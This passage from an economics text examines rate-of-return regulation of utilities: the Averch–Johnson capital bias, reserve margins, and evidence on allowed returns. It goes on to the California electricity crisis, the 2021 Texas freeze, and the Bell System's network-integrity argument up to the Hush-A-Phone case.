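where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the profit the firm would gain if the regulator let it earn one more dollar above the cap. The term after the minus sign is positive, so the firm keeps adding capital even after the last unit brings in less than it costs. It hires labour only up to the point where it pays. The firm therefore acts as if capital were cheaper than it really is, and produces its output with too much capital and too little labour. This is the *Averch–Johnson effect*.

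The reason is easier to see when the firm is exactly at the cap. Its profit is then

π = (s − r)K

If investors require a 7 percent return and the commission allows 8 percent, each additional $100 million of capital brings in $1 million a year more than investors require.

*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university lecture note, points out that the regulated firm uses more capital than it would need to produce its output at the lowest cost, but not necessarily more per worker than an unregulated monopolist would. Popular accounts often overstate this result. The firm's output may also be higher or lower than the monopolist's. Lowering the allowed return, s, towards the cost of capital, r, makes the distortion worse, because the firm needs more capital to justify the same revenue. If s equals r, the firm has no reason to prefer one mix of capital and labour over another or to keep its costs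 down.

Suppose a utility expects demand on hot afternoons to exceed what a substation can carry. It could build a bigger one for $10 million, or pay local factories $600,000 a year to use less power on those afternoons. If investors again require a 7 percent return, the regulator allows 8 percent, and the substation lasts thirty years, customers would pay about $1.13 million for it in the first year. That charge would fall over time, but the factory deal would still be cheaper over the thirty years. The substation would earn the utility's investors $100,000 more than they require in the first year. The factory deal would earn them nothing, because the utility passes its cost through to customers without a margin.

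This model assumes that the regulator enforces the cap continuously. Joskow objects that, in practice, prices stay fixed between rate cases, often for several years. If the small utility in the table cuts its operating costs by $1 million the day after its case ends, it keeps that $1 million every year until the next case. If it builds a substation then, it normally can't charge for it until the next case. The delay therefore makes operating savings more attractive and new equipment less so.

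But the utility has a lot of influence over the length of the delay, because it usually decides when to file a new case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities waited longer when their existing return was generous. Each extra year between cases was associated with a gap about 0.14 percentage points wider between the allowed return and the interest rate on government bonds.

### How much spare capacity is enough

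Power stations are the largest purchase a utility can justify on grounds of reliability. The duty to serve requires enough generating capacity to meet the yearly peak. Joskow notes that demand at the peak can be three times its lowest level. Utilities could not store power economically, so some of that capacity stood idle most of the time.

They also need spare generating capacity in case a generator breaks down or the weather is hotter than forecast. The *reserve margin* is the capacity held above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A system with a peak of 1,000 megawatts and a 15 percent margin has 1,150 megawatts of capacity. American planners have traditionally set the margin by a rule called "one day in ten years", which allows supply to fall short of demand on about one day per decade.

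The rule implies a price for lost power, though planners don't need to state one. One more megawatt of capacity helps only when there is a shortage, and it then saves one megawatt-hour in every hour the shortage lasts. It is worth building as long as its yearly cost, c, is no more than the number of shortage hours per year, h, multiplied by the value of the power saved, V. At the point where the planner should stop building,

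V = c / h

Economists call V the *value of lost load*. It is what another megawatt-hour is worth to the customers who would otherwise be cut off.

Suppose a megawatt of spare capacity costs $100,000 a year. If one day in ten years means 24 hours of shortage per decade, h is 2.4 hours a year and V is about $41,700 per megawatt-hour. At 2 kilowatts per home, a megawatt-hour keeps 500 homes running for an hour, so the rule makes sense if each household would pay about $83 to avoid losing power for that hour. Many households probably wouldn't pay that much, at least to avoid a short outage they knew about in advance, but a hospital or a factory might pay far more.

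The answer depends heavily on the assumed hours. Planners can also take the rule to mean one shortage per decade, however short, which makes the implied value much higher:

| Shortage allowed | Hours per year | Implied value of a megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours per decade | 10 | $10,000 |
| 24 hours per decade | 2.4 | $41,700 |
| One five-hour shortage per decade | 0.5 | $200,000 |

Researchers can test these figures by asking customers what an outage would cost them or what they would pay to avoid it. If the average answer were $10,000, the efficient system would be short for ten hours a year, and the one-day rule would require more spare plant than customers want. But no single survey figure is enough, because the answers depend on who the customers are, how long the outage lasts and whether they had warning.

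A utility can also reduce the capacity it needs by charging more at busy times. In the simplest version that Joskow describes, customers pay for fuel and capacity at the peak but only for fuel at other times. Low off-peak prices can create a new peak, however. In the 1960s and 1970s, some countries made night-time power so cheap that customers installed electric heating, and demand then peaked on cold winter nights.

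*The Averch-Johnson Effect* treats the rarity of peak pricing in the United States as a sign of capital bias, since peak pricing would reduce peak demand and therefore the number of power stations in the rate base. This is plausible, but peak pricing also requires more expensive meters, which may not have been worth installing for small customers.

The one-day rule alone isn't evidence of the Averch–Johnson effect, because a city-owned utility with no shareholders could follow it too. The effect matters when someone proposes a smaller reserve margin, because a private utility with a generous allowed return has little reason to support the change. The utility earns money on every spare plant it owns, whether or not the plant runs.

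### Evidence on costs and capital

Early tests of the Averch–Johnson effect gave mixed results. In the 1970s Léon Courville, Robert Spann and H. Craig Petersen each found signs that American electric utilities used too much capital, but David Baron and Robert Taggart did not. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis describe the older evidence as generally weak. Most of the studies compared firms rather than following each one over time, examined single plants rather than whole companies, or had small samples.

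Better evidence came after some states opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) compared power plants that had left rate-of-return regulation with similar plants that had not. The deregulated plants paid substantially less for coal and bought it from more productive mines. They also tended to use less capital-intensive ways of controlling sulphur pollution.

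The sulphur result bears most directly on capital bias, because a plant can either install an expensive device to clean its exhaust, which adds to the rate base, or burn coal with less sulphur, which is an operating cost. The fall in coal prices has a different explanation. A regulated utility passes its fuel bill on to customers, so it gains little by bargaining hard.

In a reply to a comment on his work, Cicala (2021) explained that the average fall in coal prices depended heavily on plants that had been locked into expensive long-term contracts. These plants had paid unusually high prices, but they responded to deregulation as other plants did. Both coal and gas plants cut the price they paid for fuel by about as much as they had been overpaying compared with their neighbours. So deregulation wouldn't save much at a plant that hadn't been overpaying.

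Operating costs fell too. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) found that efficiency improved most at investor-owned plants in states that restructured and least at publicly owned plants, which the reforms hardly touched. *Heterogeneous Divestiture* (2021) reports that the 2007 study found affected plants cut spending on labour and other non-fuel items by 3 to 12 percent for the same output.

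These savings show that regulated plants were wasteful, but not that they had too much capital. The Averch–Johnson model predicts too little labour for the amount of capital, and these plants apparently had more labour than they needed. The cuts in non-fuel spending could also include cuts to maintenance that a plant will later need, so we can't tell from the figure whether reliability suffered.

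### Allowed returns today

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis provide the most direct recent test, which starts from what commissions allow shareholders to earn. To estimate what shareholders actually require, they mainly used a standard formula from finance:

required return = risk-free rate + β × market premium

The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over government bonds, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. Suppose government bonds pay 4 percent, the premium is 5 percent and a utility's β is 0.6. Its shareholders then require 7 percent (4 + 0.6 × 5), so a commission that allows 10 percent gives them 3 percentage points more than they require.

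Their central estimate of this gap was generally 2 to 5 percentage points over the past three decades, or 0.5 to 2 points with assumptions more favourable to the utilities. Those assumptions also imply that utilities earned far less than their cost of equity in the 1980s and 1990s, which is hard to believe because they kept investing heavily. British regulators allowed returns up to 4 points lower and utilities there still attracted investment, although the two countries' utilities differ in many ways.

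The gap had grown because allowed returns fell much less than interest rates did. Commissions raised allowed returns fairly quickly when government bond rates rose, but lowered them more slowly when rates fell. They also often rounded the return to a whole number, even though a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. Allowed returns were about 0.3 percentage points lower in cases that went to a ruling than in cases the parties settled.

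When the gap was one percentage point wider, utilities had 3 to 4 percent more capital, or about $300 million to $400 million for a utility with $10 billion of equipment. Operating expenses did not clearly change. In a 2026 version of the paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis widened the range to 2 to 4 percent. It is still somewhat uncertain whether the wider gap caused the increase in capital, because a commission that wants more investment might allow a higher return to get it.

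Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities had more capital where the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital was wider. They present this as possible new evidence of the Averch–Johnson effect, but it fits the original model badly, because in that model the firm uses more capital as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital. Their result better fits the simpler story of the substation, in which a utility builds more when building earns it more.

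The extra spending showed up most clearly in local distribution lines. The estimate for power stations was larger but not precise enough to be statistically significant, so the study can't show that generous returns lead to high reserve margins. Many power stations are also no longer in a rate base. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, independent producers now generate about 45 percent of the electricity that reaches customers, and investor-owned utilities about 36 percent.

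### Whether the excess is cheap insurance

Utilities rarely have to pay for their customers' blackout losses, so a utility that considered only its own costs might buy too little protection against blackouts. A bias towards capital investment counteracts this, and some overinvestment could be worth the cost.

In the earlier example of a system with a 1,000-megawatt peak, another 50 megawatts of spare plant, at $100,000 per megawatt a year, would cost $5 million a year. That is about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour if the system sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If a serious blackout would deprive customers of 20,000 megawatt-hours, each worth $10,000 to them, it would cost them $200 million. The extra plant would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a blackout by 2.5 percentage points a year. If planners are unsure how likely a blackout is, building slightly too much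 costs less than building slightly too little.

Utilities may not be building too much overall. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis point to permit requirements and other barriers that discourage investment in the grid, and they take no position on the right amount of capital. They call the Averch–Johnson effect "second order" for consumers' bills.

Their figures nevertheless make the excess return look like poor insurance. They estimate that it cost consumers an average of about $7.2 billion a year, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. About $6.2 billion of this was a higher return on capital that utilities would have owned anyway, so it paid for no new equipment. Only about $1 billion came from additional capital. Investors need a fair return before they will pay for power lines, but by these estimates utilities could have raised the money for less.

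The additional equipment may also be the wrong kind. A new power station doesn't help when a storm brings down a line, but if the commission accepts both, the utility earns the same percentage on a nearly useless asset as on a useful one. The insurance argument is a good reason to set a demanding reliability standard, but not a reason to let a utility earn more by meeting it with a substation than by paying factories to use less power.

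### Paying for results

One response is to lower the allowed return. *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (American Economic Liberties Project, 2025) argues that commissions should set the return equal to the utility's cost of capital. This would remove the reward for unnecessary equipment, but commissions can only estimate the cost of capital. If a commission set the return too low, the utility would lose money on every new line and have a reason to put off even necessary ones. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest more modest changes, such as a fixed schedule for rate cases and more financial expertise at commissions. They would also have the commission publish its own estimate of the return before the utility asks for one.

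*Performance-based regulation* ties part of a utility's earnings to results. Some commissions now set several years of prices in advance, so that a utility keeps what it saves during those years. Others use a "sliding scale" that divides unexpected profits or losses between the utility and its customers. Commissions can also compare a utility's costs with those of similar companies, so that a wasteful one can't raise its prices just by reporting higher costs. About 135 investor-owned distribution companies report their costs under the same accounting rules, but Joskow and Schmalensee think American regulators make these comparisons less often than they should.

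All of these plans strengthen the incentive to save money, and maintenance is easy to cut. Joskow warns that a utility may respond to badly designed incentives by providing worse service. For example, a utility that trims fewer trees near its power lines saves money immediately, while the resulting outages come later.

Suppose a utility with 100,000 customers stops trimming trees, which saves it $1 million a year. Outages don't increase for two years, but in the third the average customer loses power for an extra half hour, or 50,000 customer-hours in total. A penalty of $20 per customer-hour would cost the utility $1 million, which cancels only that year's saving. If the price plan ends after the third year, the penalty would have to exceed $60 per customer-hour to make skipping the trimming unprofitable. The commission could instead require the utility to trim the trees along every line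 on a fixed schedule, and send its own inspectors to check.

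## Reliability failures after electricity restructuring in California and Texas

A traditional utility had to build enough power stations to meet the yearly peak in demand, and it earned a return on each one. In the 1990s many states ended this arrangement for generation and opened it to competition, which economists call *restructuring*. "Deregulation" is less accurate because, as Borenstein and Bushnell (2015) point out in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still has legal authority over wholesale prices.

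In the early 1990s much of the country had more generating capacity than it needed. Customers paid the average cost of all of it. The wholesale price was lower because it was close to the cost of generating one more megawatt-hour, which cheap natural gas kept down. Large industrial customers wanted to buy at the wholesale price instead. Borenstein and Bushnell think restructuring came about more from this wish to shift costs to others than from any hope of running plants better. If so, support for competition should fade whenever wholesale prices rise well above average cost.

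### Who makes sure there is enough power

Restructuring divided the old utility's job among several organisations. Independent companies own many of the power stations and build new ones only if they expect a profit. They generated 1.6 percent of American electricity in 1997 and just under 35 percent in 2012. By then they also owned almost half of the country's nuclear generation. A nonprofit *independent system operator* runs the high-voltage grid and keeps supply equal to demand from moment to moment. The local utility still owns the wires, and it often has to buy power for customers who haven't chosen another supplier.

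A system operator that foresees a shortage years ahead therefore cannot build a power station to prevent it. It has to rely on prices or rules to get other companies to build.

Prices balance supply and demand less smoothly for electricity than for most goods. Borenstein (2002) explains in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets* that demand barely responds to price, storage is prohibitively expensive, and plants cannot produce beyond a fixed limit. The market therefore moves between surplus and shortage, and sellers can push prices up further during a shortage.

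In an *energy-only market*, such as the one in Texas, a plant earns money only by selling electricity and a few services that keep the grid stable. A plant that runs only during shortages must recover its yearly cost in those few hours. If a megawatt of capacity costs $100,000 a year and the one-day-in-ten-years rule allows 2.4 hours of shortage a year, the price in those hours must be about $41,700 per megawatt-hour, which is the value of lost load that the rule implies. In early 2021 Texas capped the price at $9,000. At that price, the plant needs about 11 hours of shortage a year to recover its cost. Most plants also earn something in ordinary hours, so the gap is smaller in practice, but a low cap still means fewer plants or more frequent shortages.

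The alternative is a *capacity market*. The system operator forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin, and holds an auction in which plant owners offer to be available. Winners receive a payment for each megawatt whether or not they generate, and they keep any revenue from selling electricity. In the example, a payment of $274 a day would cover the $100,000. PJM, the system operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest, runs the best-known capacity market.

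Customers in a capacity market pay for idle plants, much as they did under the old utilities, but competition among plant owners sets the price. Owners promise that their plants will be available, but the payment doesn't guarantee that the plants will run when needed. In December 2022, many plants in the PJM market that had accepted these payments failed in the cold.

### California's frozen prices and daily purchases

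California's restructured market opened in April 1998 without a capacity market. The state told its two largest utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants in California, and they eventually sold all of them. The utilities kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants, but these produced much less electricity than their customers used. About 88 percent of demand stayed with the utilities rather than switching to other suppliers.

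California froze retail rates for up to four years, which left the utilities about $65 per megawatt-hour to buy power. They had to buy it in next-day or same-day markets. In 1999 they asked for permission to sign longer contracts, but the state commission first refused and then allowed only limited ones. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) describes the utilities as "selling long and buying short", since they had promised power for years at a fixed price but were buying it a day at a time. No other electricity market had combined these rules.

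The arrangement caused little alarm for two years because wholesale prices were mostly well below $65. In 2000 several things combined to raise prices. Natural gas prices soared, May and June were unusually hot across the West, and low rivers in the Northwest left less hydropower for California to import. The price of pollution permits for power plants around Los Angeles rose nearly tenfold between April and September. Developers had also added hardly any plants in the state since the early 1990s, first because there was a surplus and then because nobody knew what the new rules would be. The average wholesale price rose from $32 in August 1999 to $166 in August 2000.

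Most customers had no reason to use less power, because the freeze kept their bills the same. San Diego's utility had already left the freeze and passed the increase on to its customers. They protested, and the legislature capped their rate at $65 as well.

### How much of the increase was market power

A company with several power stations can sometimes earn more by switching one off, even without conspiring with anyone. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 megawatts of capacity that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run. At a market price of $60, it earns $10,000 an hour. If it withholds 200 megawatts, buyers have to turn to a more expensive plant, and the price rises to $100. The company then makes $50 per megawatt-hour on its remaining 800 megawatts, or $40,000 an hour.

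Long-term contracts remove most of this incentive. If the company has already sold 900 megawatts at $60 and then withholds 200, it has to buy 100 megawatts at $100 to fulfill the contract, and its hourly profit falls from $10,000 to $4,000. California had kept its utilities in the daily market, which left sellers free to gain from high prices.

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated how much of the cost of wholesale electricity came from sellers' power to influence prices. For every hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they calculated what the price would have been if no seller had that power. They ranked the state's fossil-fuel plants by the cost of fuel, upkeep and pollution permits, and found the most expensive plant needed after nuclear, hydroelectric and imported power had met part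 of the demand. They used that plant's running cost as the competitive price. Because plants break down unpredictably, they repeated the calculation 100 times for each hour with different random breakdowns. They attributed the difference between the actual and competitive prices to market power.

| June to October | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs under competition | $0.95 billion | $2.43 billion | 21% |
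| Competitive rents | $0.71 billion | $2.10 billion | 20% |
| Market power | $0.38 billion | $4.45 billion | 59% |
| Total wholesale cost | $2.04 billion | $8.98 billion | |

*Competitive rents* are what cheaper plants earn when an expensive plant sets the price for everyone. They grow when power is scarce and also when the expensive plant's fuel costs more, so the 20 percent does not measure scarcity alone.

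The 59 percent also includes any increase above competitive prices that had other causes, such as confusion or poor judgement by sellers or the people running the market. But Borenstein and colleagues mostly chose assumptions that would understate market power. Their estimate was also close to zero in the low-demand months from December to April, when sellers had the least power over prices, which suggests that they hadn't left out a large ordinary cost.

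At any given level of demand on California's own fossil-fuel plants, sellers in 2000 raised prices above cost by about the same proportion as before. But average imports fell from 6,764 megawatts in the late summer of 1999 to 3,627 a year later. Total demand grew by only 6 percent, yet the state's fossil-fuel plants had to supply about 76 percent more power, so there were many more hours when buyers could not do without them.

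### Blackouts in the low season

By mid-December the utilities were paying almost $400 for power that they resold for $65, and by the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day. In January 2001 they stopped paying suppliers, who became unwilling to sell to them. The state began buying power itself and had spent about $8 billion by May. Pacific Gas & Electric filed for bankruptcy in April.

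California's rolling blackouts came in the winter and spring of 2001, when demand was well below the summer peak. At times between November and May, as much as 16,000 megawatts of capacity was out of service. This was about 35 percent of the capacity in the system operator's area, roughly double the normal share. Plant owners said the outages occurred because they had run the plants too hard over the summer or were installing pollution controls. State officials suspected some owners of keeping plants off to raise prices. FERC checked several plants, many by telephone, and found no evidence that they had been kept off for this reason. Congress's auditors later criticised the quality of FERC's work.

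California had the power plants but had lost any reliable way to make their owners run them, so a shortage of plants doesn't explain these blackouts well. A traditional utility could also have had breakdowns, but it would not have withheld power for fear of not getting paid, because it was its own supplier.

Prices fell sharply in June 2001. FERC had just ordered plants to offer all their available power and had limited spot prices across the West, but natural gas had also become cheaper, customers were using less electricity and idle plants were returning to service. By then California had signed about $50 billion of long-term contracts, at prices that soon looked too high.

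Joskow blames the way California carried out its reforms rather than deregulation itself, along with "a good deal of bad luck and ineffective government responses", according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms*. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Electricity Restructuring* argues instead that the problems were systemic, and recommends abandoning restructuring for a freer market.

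Joskow's view fits the details better, since most of the damage came from two rules that lawmakers and regulators could have left out. But California's market design came out of bargaining between interest groups, as the designs of new electricity markets usually do. Some risk of a bad design should therefore count against restructuring, even if a better design was available.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

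The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit, manages the grid in most of the state. The fullest account of the grid's failure is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes and enforces technical standards for the grid under FERC's supervision.

Gas wells started to freeze on 7 February, about a week before the blackouts, and some owners shut theirs to prevent damage. Ice also formed on wind turbine blades. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana eventually fell by more than half from its January average. Many gas-fired power stations had contracts that let suppliers or pipelines interrupt their fuel, so they ran short as households were turning up the heating.

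On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Overnight, power stations failed faster than ERCOT could replace their output. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered the first *load shedding*, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

The grid's alternating current normally runs at 60 cycles per second and slows when demand exceeds supply. Generators may disconnect to avoid damage if the frequency stays at or below 59.4 cycles for nine minutes. That night it stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, about 17,000 more megawatts could have disconnected, and the whole ERCOT grid might have gone dark. Operators prevented this by cutting off power to more customers.

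Some of the power cuts worsened the shortage by stopping equipment that supplied gas to power stations. Local grid companies treated a gas facility as critical only if its owner had notified them, and some owners had not.

For more than two days, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity unavailable, nearly half of its record winter demand. At the worst point it was cutting off 20,000 megawatts of demand. Local power companies had planned for much smaller cuts and had trouble rotating the outages among neighbourhoods, so some stayed dark for days while others kept their power.

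More than 4.5 million people lost electricity, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC report at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Estimates that compare all deaths during the storm with the usual number are higher, at several hundred, because officials don't always recognise cold as the cause. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

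In Texas and the neighbouring states the storm hit, 1,045 generating units failed or produced less than they should have. Of these, 58 percent burned gas and 27 percent were wind farms. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the failures, and fuel problems caused 31 percent.

### Why a high price did not protect the plants

On paper, a price of $9,000 per megawatt-hour was easily high enough to pay for insulation and heating cables. At that price, a 500-megawatt plant takes in $4.5 million in an hour. El Paso Electric, a regulated utility in far west Texas, had spent that much repairing and winterising three old power stations after an earlier freeze. A 500-megawatt plant running throughout 70 hours of shortage would have taken in $315 million. Even if such a storm came only once in twenty years, that would average almost $16 million a year before fuel costs.

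One obstacle was fuel supply, because a plant owner can insulate the plant's pipes but not another company's gas well, and even a well-protected plant earns nothing without gas.

The reward also depends on other companies' plants failing. If most owners prepare, there is hardly any shortage and the price seldom reaches the cap. If the price reached $9,000 for only two hours in twenty years, the same plant would gain an average of $450,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of protecting it. An owner who expects competitors to prepare therefore has less reason to prepare. This is tolerable in theory, because some owners would still add protection until further protection cost more than it earned. But they would have to judge a rare event well, and managers who skip the expense look good in every mild winter.

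The owner of a plant that froze lost sales and might have had to buy expensive power to honour contracts. But like the old utilities, the owner didn't have to pay for customers' losses.

Many owners thought their plants were ready for the cold. Of the freeze-related failures across the region, 81 percent happened at temperatures that the unit was supposed to withstand. ERCOT required owners to file a declaration about their winter preparations, and 147 of 153 had done so. Higher electricity prices would not have corrected a mistake that nobody had noticed, but an inspector might have found it.

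Earlier freezes had given Texas plenty of warning. After a freeze in 1989, the Texas utility commission recommended better winter protection but did not require it, and the effort lapsed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shoring up the grid* (2021) quotes a federal report that found many of the generators that failed in 1989 "failed again in 2011". The 2011 inquiry made 26 recommendations for the electricity industry. It advised plant owners to maintain heating cables and insulation and to check what temperatures their plants could survive, and it advised grid companies to review which gas facilities were critical. "Those recommendations were not acted on," FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, said ten years later, according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021).

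### Whether competition was the cause

El Paso Electric's experience in the 2021 storm appears to support the kind of regulation Texas had before restructuring. The utility never joined the competitive Texas market, and only about 3,000 of its customers lost power, a third of them for less than five minutes, according to the San Antonio television station KENS 5.

But El Paso Electric had failed in February 2011, when its plants froze and hundreds of thousands of its customers lost power for extended periods, as Texas Monthly reports. It was a regulated monopoly then too, and it had not done enough to protect its plants even though a commission could have let it recover the cost from customers. Between the two storms, the company changed its equipment. It winterised its old plants and had its new ones built for freezing weather, including one that could burn fuel oil when gas ran short.

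The comparison also makes El Paso look better than it should, because the cold was milder there in 2021. El Paso Times' *Electricity primer* (2021) reports that the city's demand peaked at about 1,130 megawatts, roughly half the previous summer's record. El Paso is also on the western grid, which stretches from Mexico to Canada.

The storm itself provides a better comparison, because it also hit two regions to the north and east where regulated utilities still owned many of the plants. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) covers part of the central plains. MISO South is the southern part of another system operator's territory, around Louisiana and Arkansas. FERC and NERC collected similar figures for all three:

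| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity out of service at the worst period | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 14,500 MW |
| Largest cut for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
| Generating units with no winter plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Owners who had changed their winter plan in three years | 27% | 36% | 43% (all of MISO) |

Regulated ownership didn't guarantee winter protection. The share of units without a winter protection plan was twice as high in SPP as in ERCOT, although fewer Texas owners had recently changed their plans. All three regions lost very large amounts of capacity.

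The largest difference is in how many customers lost power. MISO imported almost 13,000 megawatts at the peak from places farther east that had escaped the worst cold, and it passed some of this on to SPP. ERCOT's lines to other grids could carry little more than 1,000 megawatts. Texas utilities had kept their grid separate long before restructuring, partly to stay outside federal regulation, so competition did not create this weakness. With another 12,000 megawatts of imports, ERCOT would still have been about 8,000 short at the worst point. Better connections would have made the blackouts much smaller, but preventing them would have required better winter protection.

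Energy-only pricing contributed less than either of these. ERCOT had enough capacity on paper to meet the record demand of 14 February. More plants of the same kind would have helped somewhat, but many would have frozen or run out of gas at the same time. A reserve margin calculated as if breakdowns were independent gives little protection against a storm that causes thousands of them.

Large blackouts in other years support the same conclusion. In 1965 much of the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power after a protective switch, called a relay, disconnected a line at a public utility's hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls. Other lines then overloaded one after another. Every company involved was a regulated monopoly or a public body. The industry founded NERC in 1968, but its standards were voluntary.

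In August 2003 a larger blackout began in Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines and its alarm software had failed. The Cato Institute notes that some scholars blame restructuring. More long-distance trade in power had put new demands on the grid, but the lines and the trees near them were the responsibility of the part of the business that had remained a regulated monopoly. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards mandatory, regardless of who owned the equipment.

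In December 2022, another severe freeze forced the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority to order rolling blackouts for the first time in its history. Duke Energy, a regulated monopoly in the Carolinas, also ordered rolling blackouts. ERCOT ordered none during that storm. The weather differed from place to place, so these outcomes don't prove that Texas had become the better system, but they do show that utilities that don't face competition also let their plants freeze.

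California offers stronger evidence against competition than Texas does. Market power and unpaid bills contributed directly to California's crisis, and neither would have arisen in the same form if the utilities had still owned the plants. In Texas, competition made it harder to tell who was responsible for winter protection, but regulated companies had neglected it too.

### Winter rules and the return of the utility

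FERC and NERC recommended requiring power station owners to identify parts that could freeze, retrofit their plants for extreme local weather, train staff every year and correct the cause of any freeze-related failure. They also recommended giving owners a chance to recover the cost of retrofits, since a regulated utility could normally expect to recover it but a competitive one could not. FERC has since approved mandatory cold-weather standards.

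Texas adopted its own winter rules, with inspections. Will McAdams, who joined the state's utility commission after the storm, told Michigan Public (2026) that companies face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A 500-megawatt plant could have earned far more, $108 million, in a day at the old price cap. But an inspector can fine an owner for missing insulation in a mild winter, while the owner loses market revenue only after the plant has failed in a storm. Regulators also lowered the cap to $5,000, so they evidently weren't counting on higher prices to solve the problem.

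A freeze in late January 2026 tested these changes. At least 13 people died across Texas, but there were no widespread power outages. Michigan Public reports that better winter protection and the storm's shorter length both helped. The grid has therefore held up in some real tests under the new rules, but none as severe as the 2021 storm.

The argument has since moved to the PJM region, where capacity prices have reached record levels as data centres increase demand faster than companies build power plants. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but these take years to build and connect, and meanwhile customers pay the higher price to existing plants. Some lawmakers and utilities in PJM states, including Pennsylvania and New Jersey, have proposed letting regulated utilities own power plants again.

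This largely fits Borenstein and Bushnell's account of the 1990s, in which customers wanted market prices when there was too much capacity. Now that there is too little, regulated prices based on cost look attractive again. A regulated return would probably make new plants easier to finance, as Insull argued in 1898, but a utility would face the same queues for equipment, permits and grid connections as an independent company, so it might not finish any sooner. Its customers would also bear the risk that the expected data centres never arrive.

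## The Bell System and the argument from network integrity

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the long-distance telephone network in the United States and owned most of the country's local telephone companies. It also owned Western Electric, which made their equipment, and Bell Laboratories, which did their research. This group of companies, the Bell System, defended its control as necessary for network integrity. A faulty telephone or a badly run line can spoil other people's service, and Bell argued that one company therefore had to control everything on the network.

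AT&T insisted on supplying every telephone because of the harm that someone else's might do. A single electric utility saves the price of a second set of wires, but that kind of cost argument doesn't apply to making telephones, because several factories can make them about as cheaply as one.

Suppose 100 firms send computer data over shared telephone equipment. A firm that sends a stronger signal gets fewer errors, which is worth $10 a month to it, but the signal leaks into other lines and costs each of the other 99 firms 50 cents a month. Each firm gains by turning up its power, but if they all do, each gains $10 and loses $49.50. A single owner of all the equipment could prevent this loss, but a limit on signal power could too, with a test to check that each device stays within it.

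### From two telephones to one system

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies quickly entered the telephone business. They began mostly in places that the Bell company had neglected, then competed with it directly in many cities. By 1907 they had nearly as many telephones as Bell. But rival networks in the same city were usually not connected, so a shop that wanted calls from all its customers had to pay for two telephones. Bell also had the only national long-distance network.

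Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, promised "universal service". He mainly meant that any subscriber should be able to call any other, not that every household should have a telephone. A network of n subscribers allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs to talk. Two separate networks of 1,000 subscribers allow 999,000 pairs between them, while a joint network of 2,000 allows 1,999,000. This benefit is large, but the two companies could also get it without merging, by running a line between their exchanges and carrying each other's calls.

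The federal government at first tried to preserve some competition. Facing an antitrust suit, AT&T promised in December 1913 to stop buying competing telephone companies, to let independents use its long-distance lines under certain conditions, and to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union. This promise, the Kingsbury Commitment, did not require Bell to connect its local network to a rival's in the same city. Customers there still needed two telephones, and many would have welcomed a merger.

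The Willis–Graham Act of 1921 exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. The Commission approved nearly all of Bell's. Most of the independent companies that survived had territories of their own.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over federal regulation of telephone service. Companies needed its permission to build new interstate lines. They also had to file *tariffs*, public lists of their prices and conditions, and the FCC could replace any it found unreasonable. The states kept control of local rates.

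Regulators used the monopoly for *cross-subsidy*, charging some customers above cost so that others could be charged below it. By the early 1980s, long-distance calls covered about a quarter of the cost of local lines, though interstate calls made up less than a tenth of the use. If a line cost $20 a month and interstate calls were 8 percent of its use, they would have covered $1.60 had the cost been divided by use. At a quarter share they covered $5, which left local customers $3.40 less to pay. State regulators also said that they set high prices for business switchboards and extension telephones to keep household service cheap.

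A competitor that sold only long-distance calls or switchboards, and paid nothing towards local lines, could undercut Bell even if it was less efficient. State regulators had a strong reason to keep such competitors out, whether or not they affected call quality.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

Bell's tariffs banned any attachment the telephone company had not supplied, and a customer who used one could lose service. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, which ruled against the company seven years later.

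AT&T argued at the hearings that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and hear distorted speech. "That's harm," its side said, according to the online History of Computer Communications. When a caller pressed the cup tightly to the face, it did weaken the sound by up to 13 decibels, to about a twentieth of its original power.

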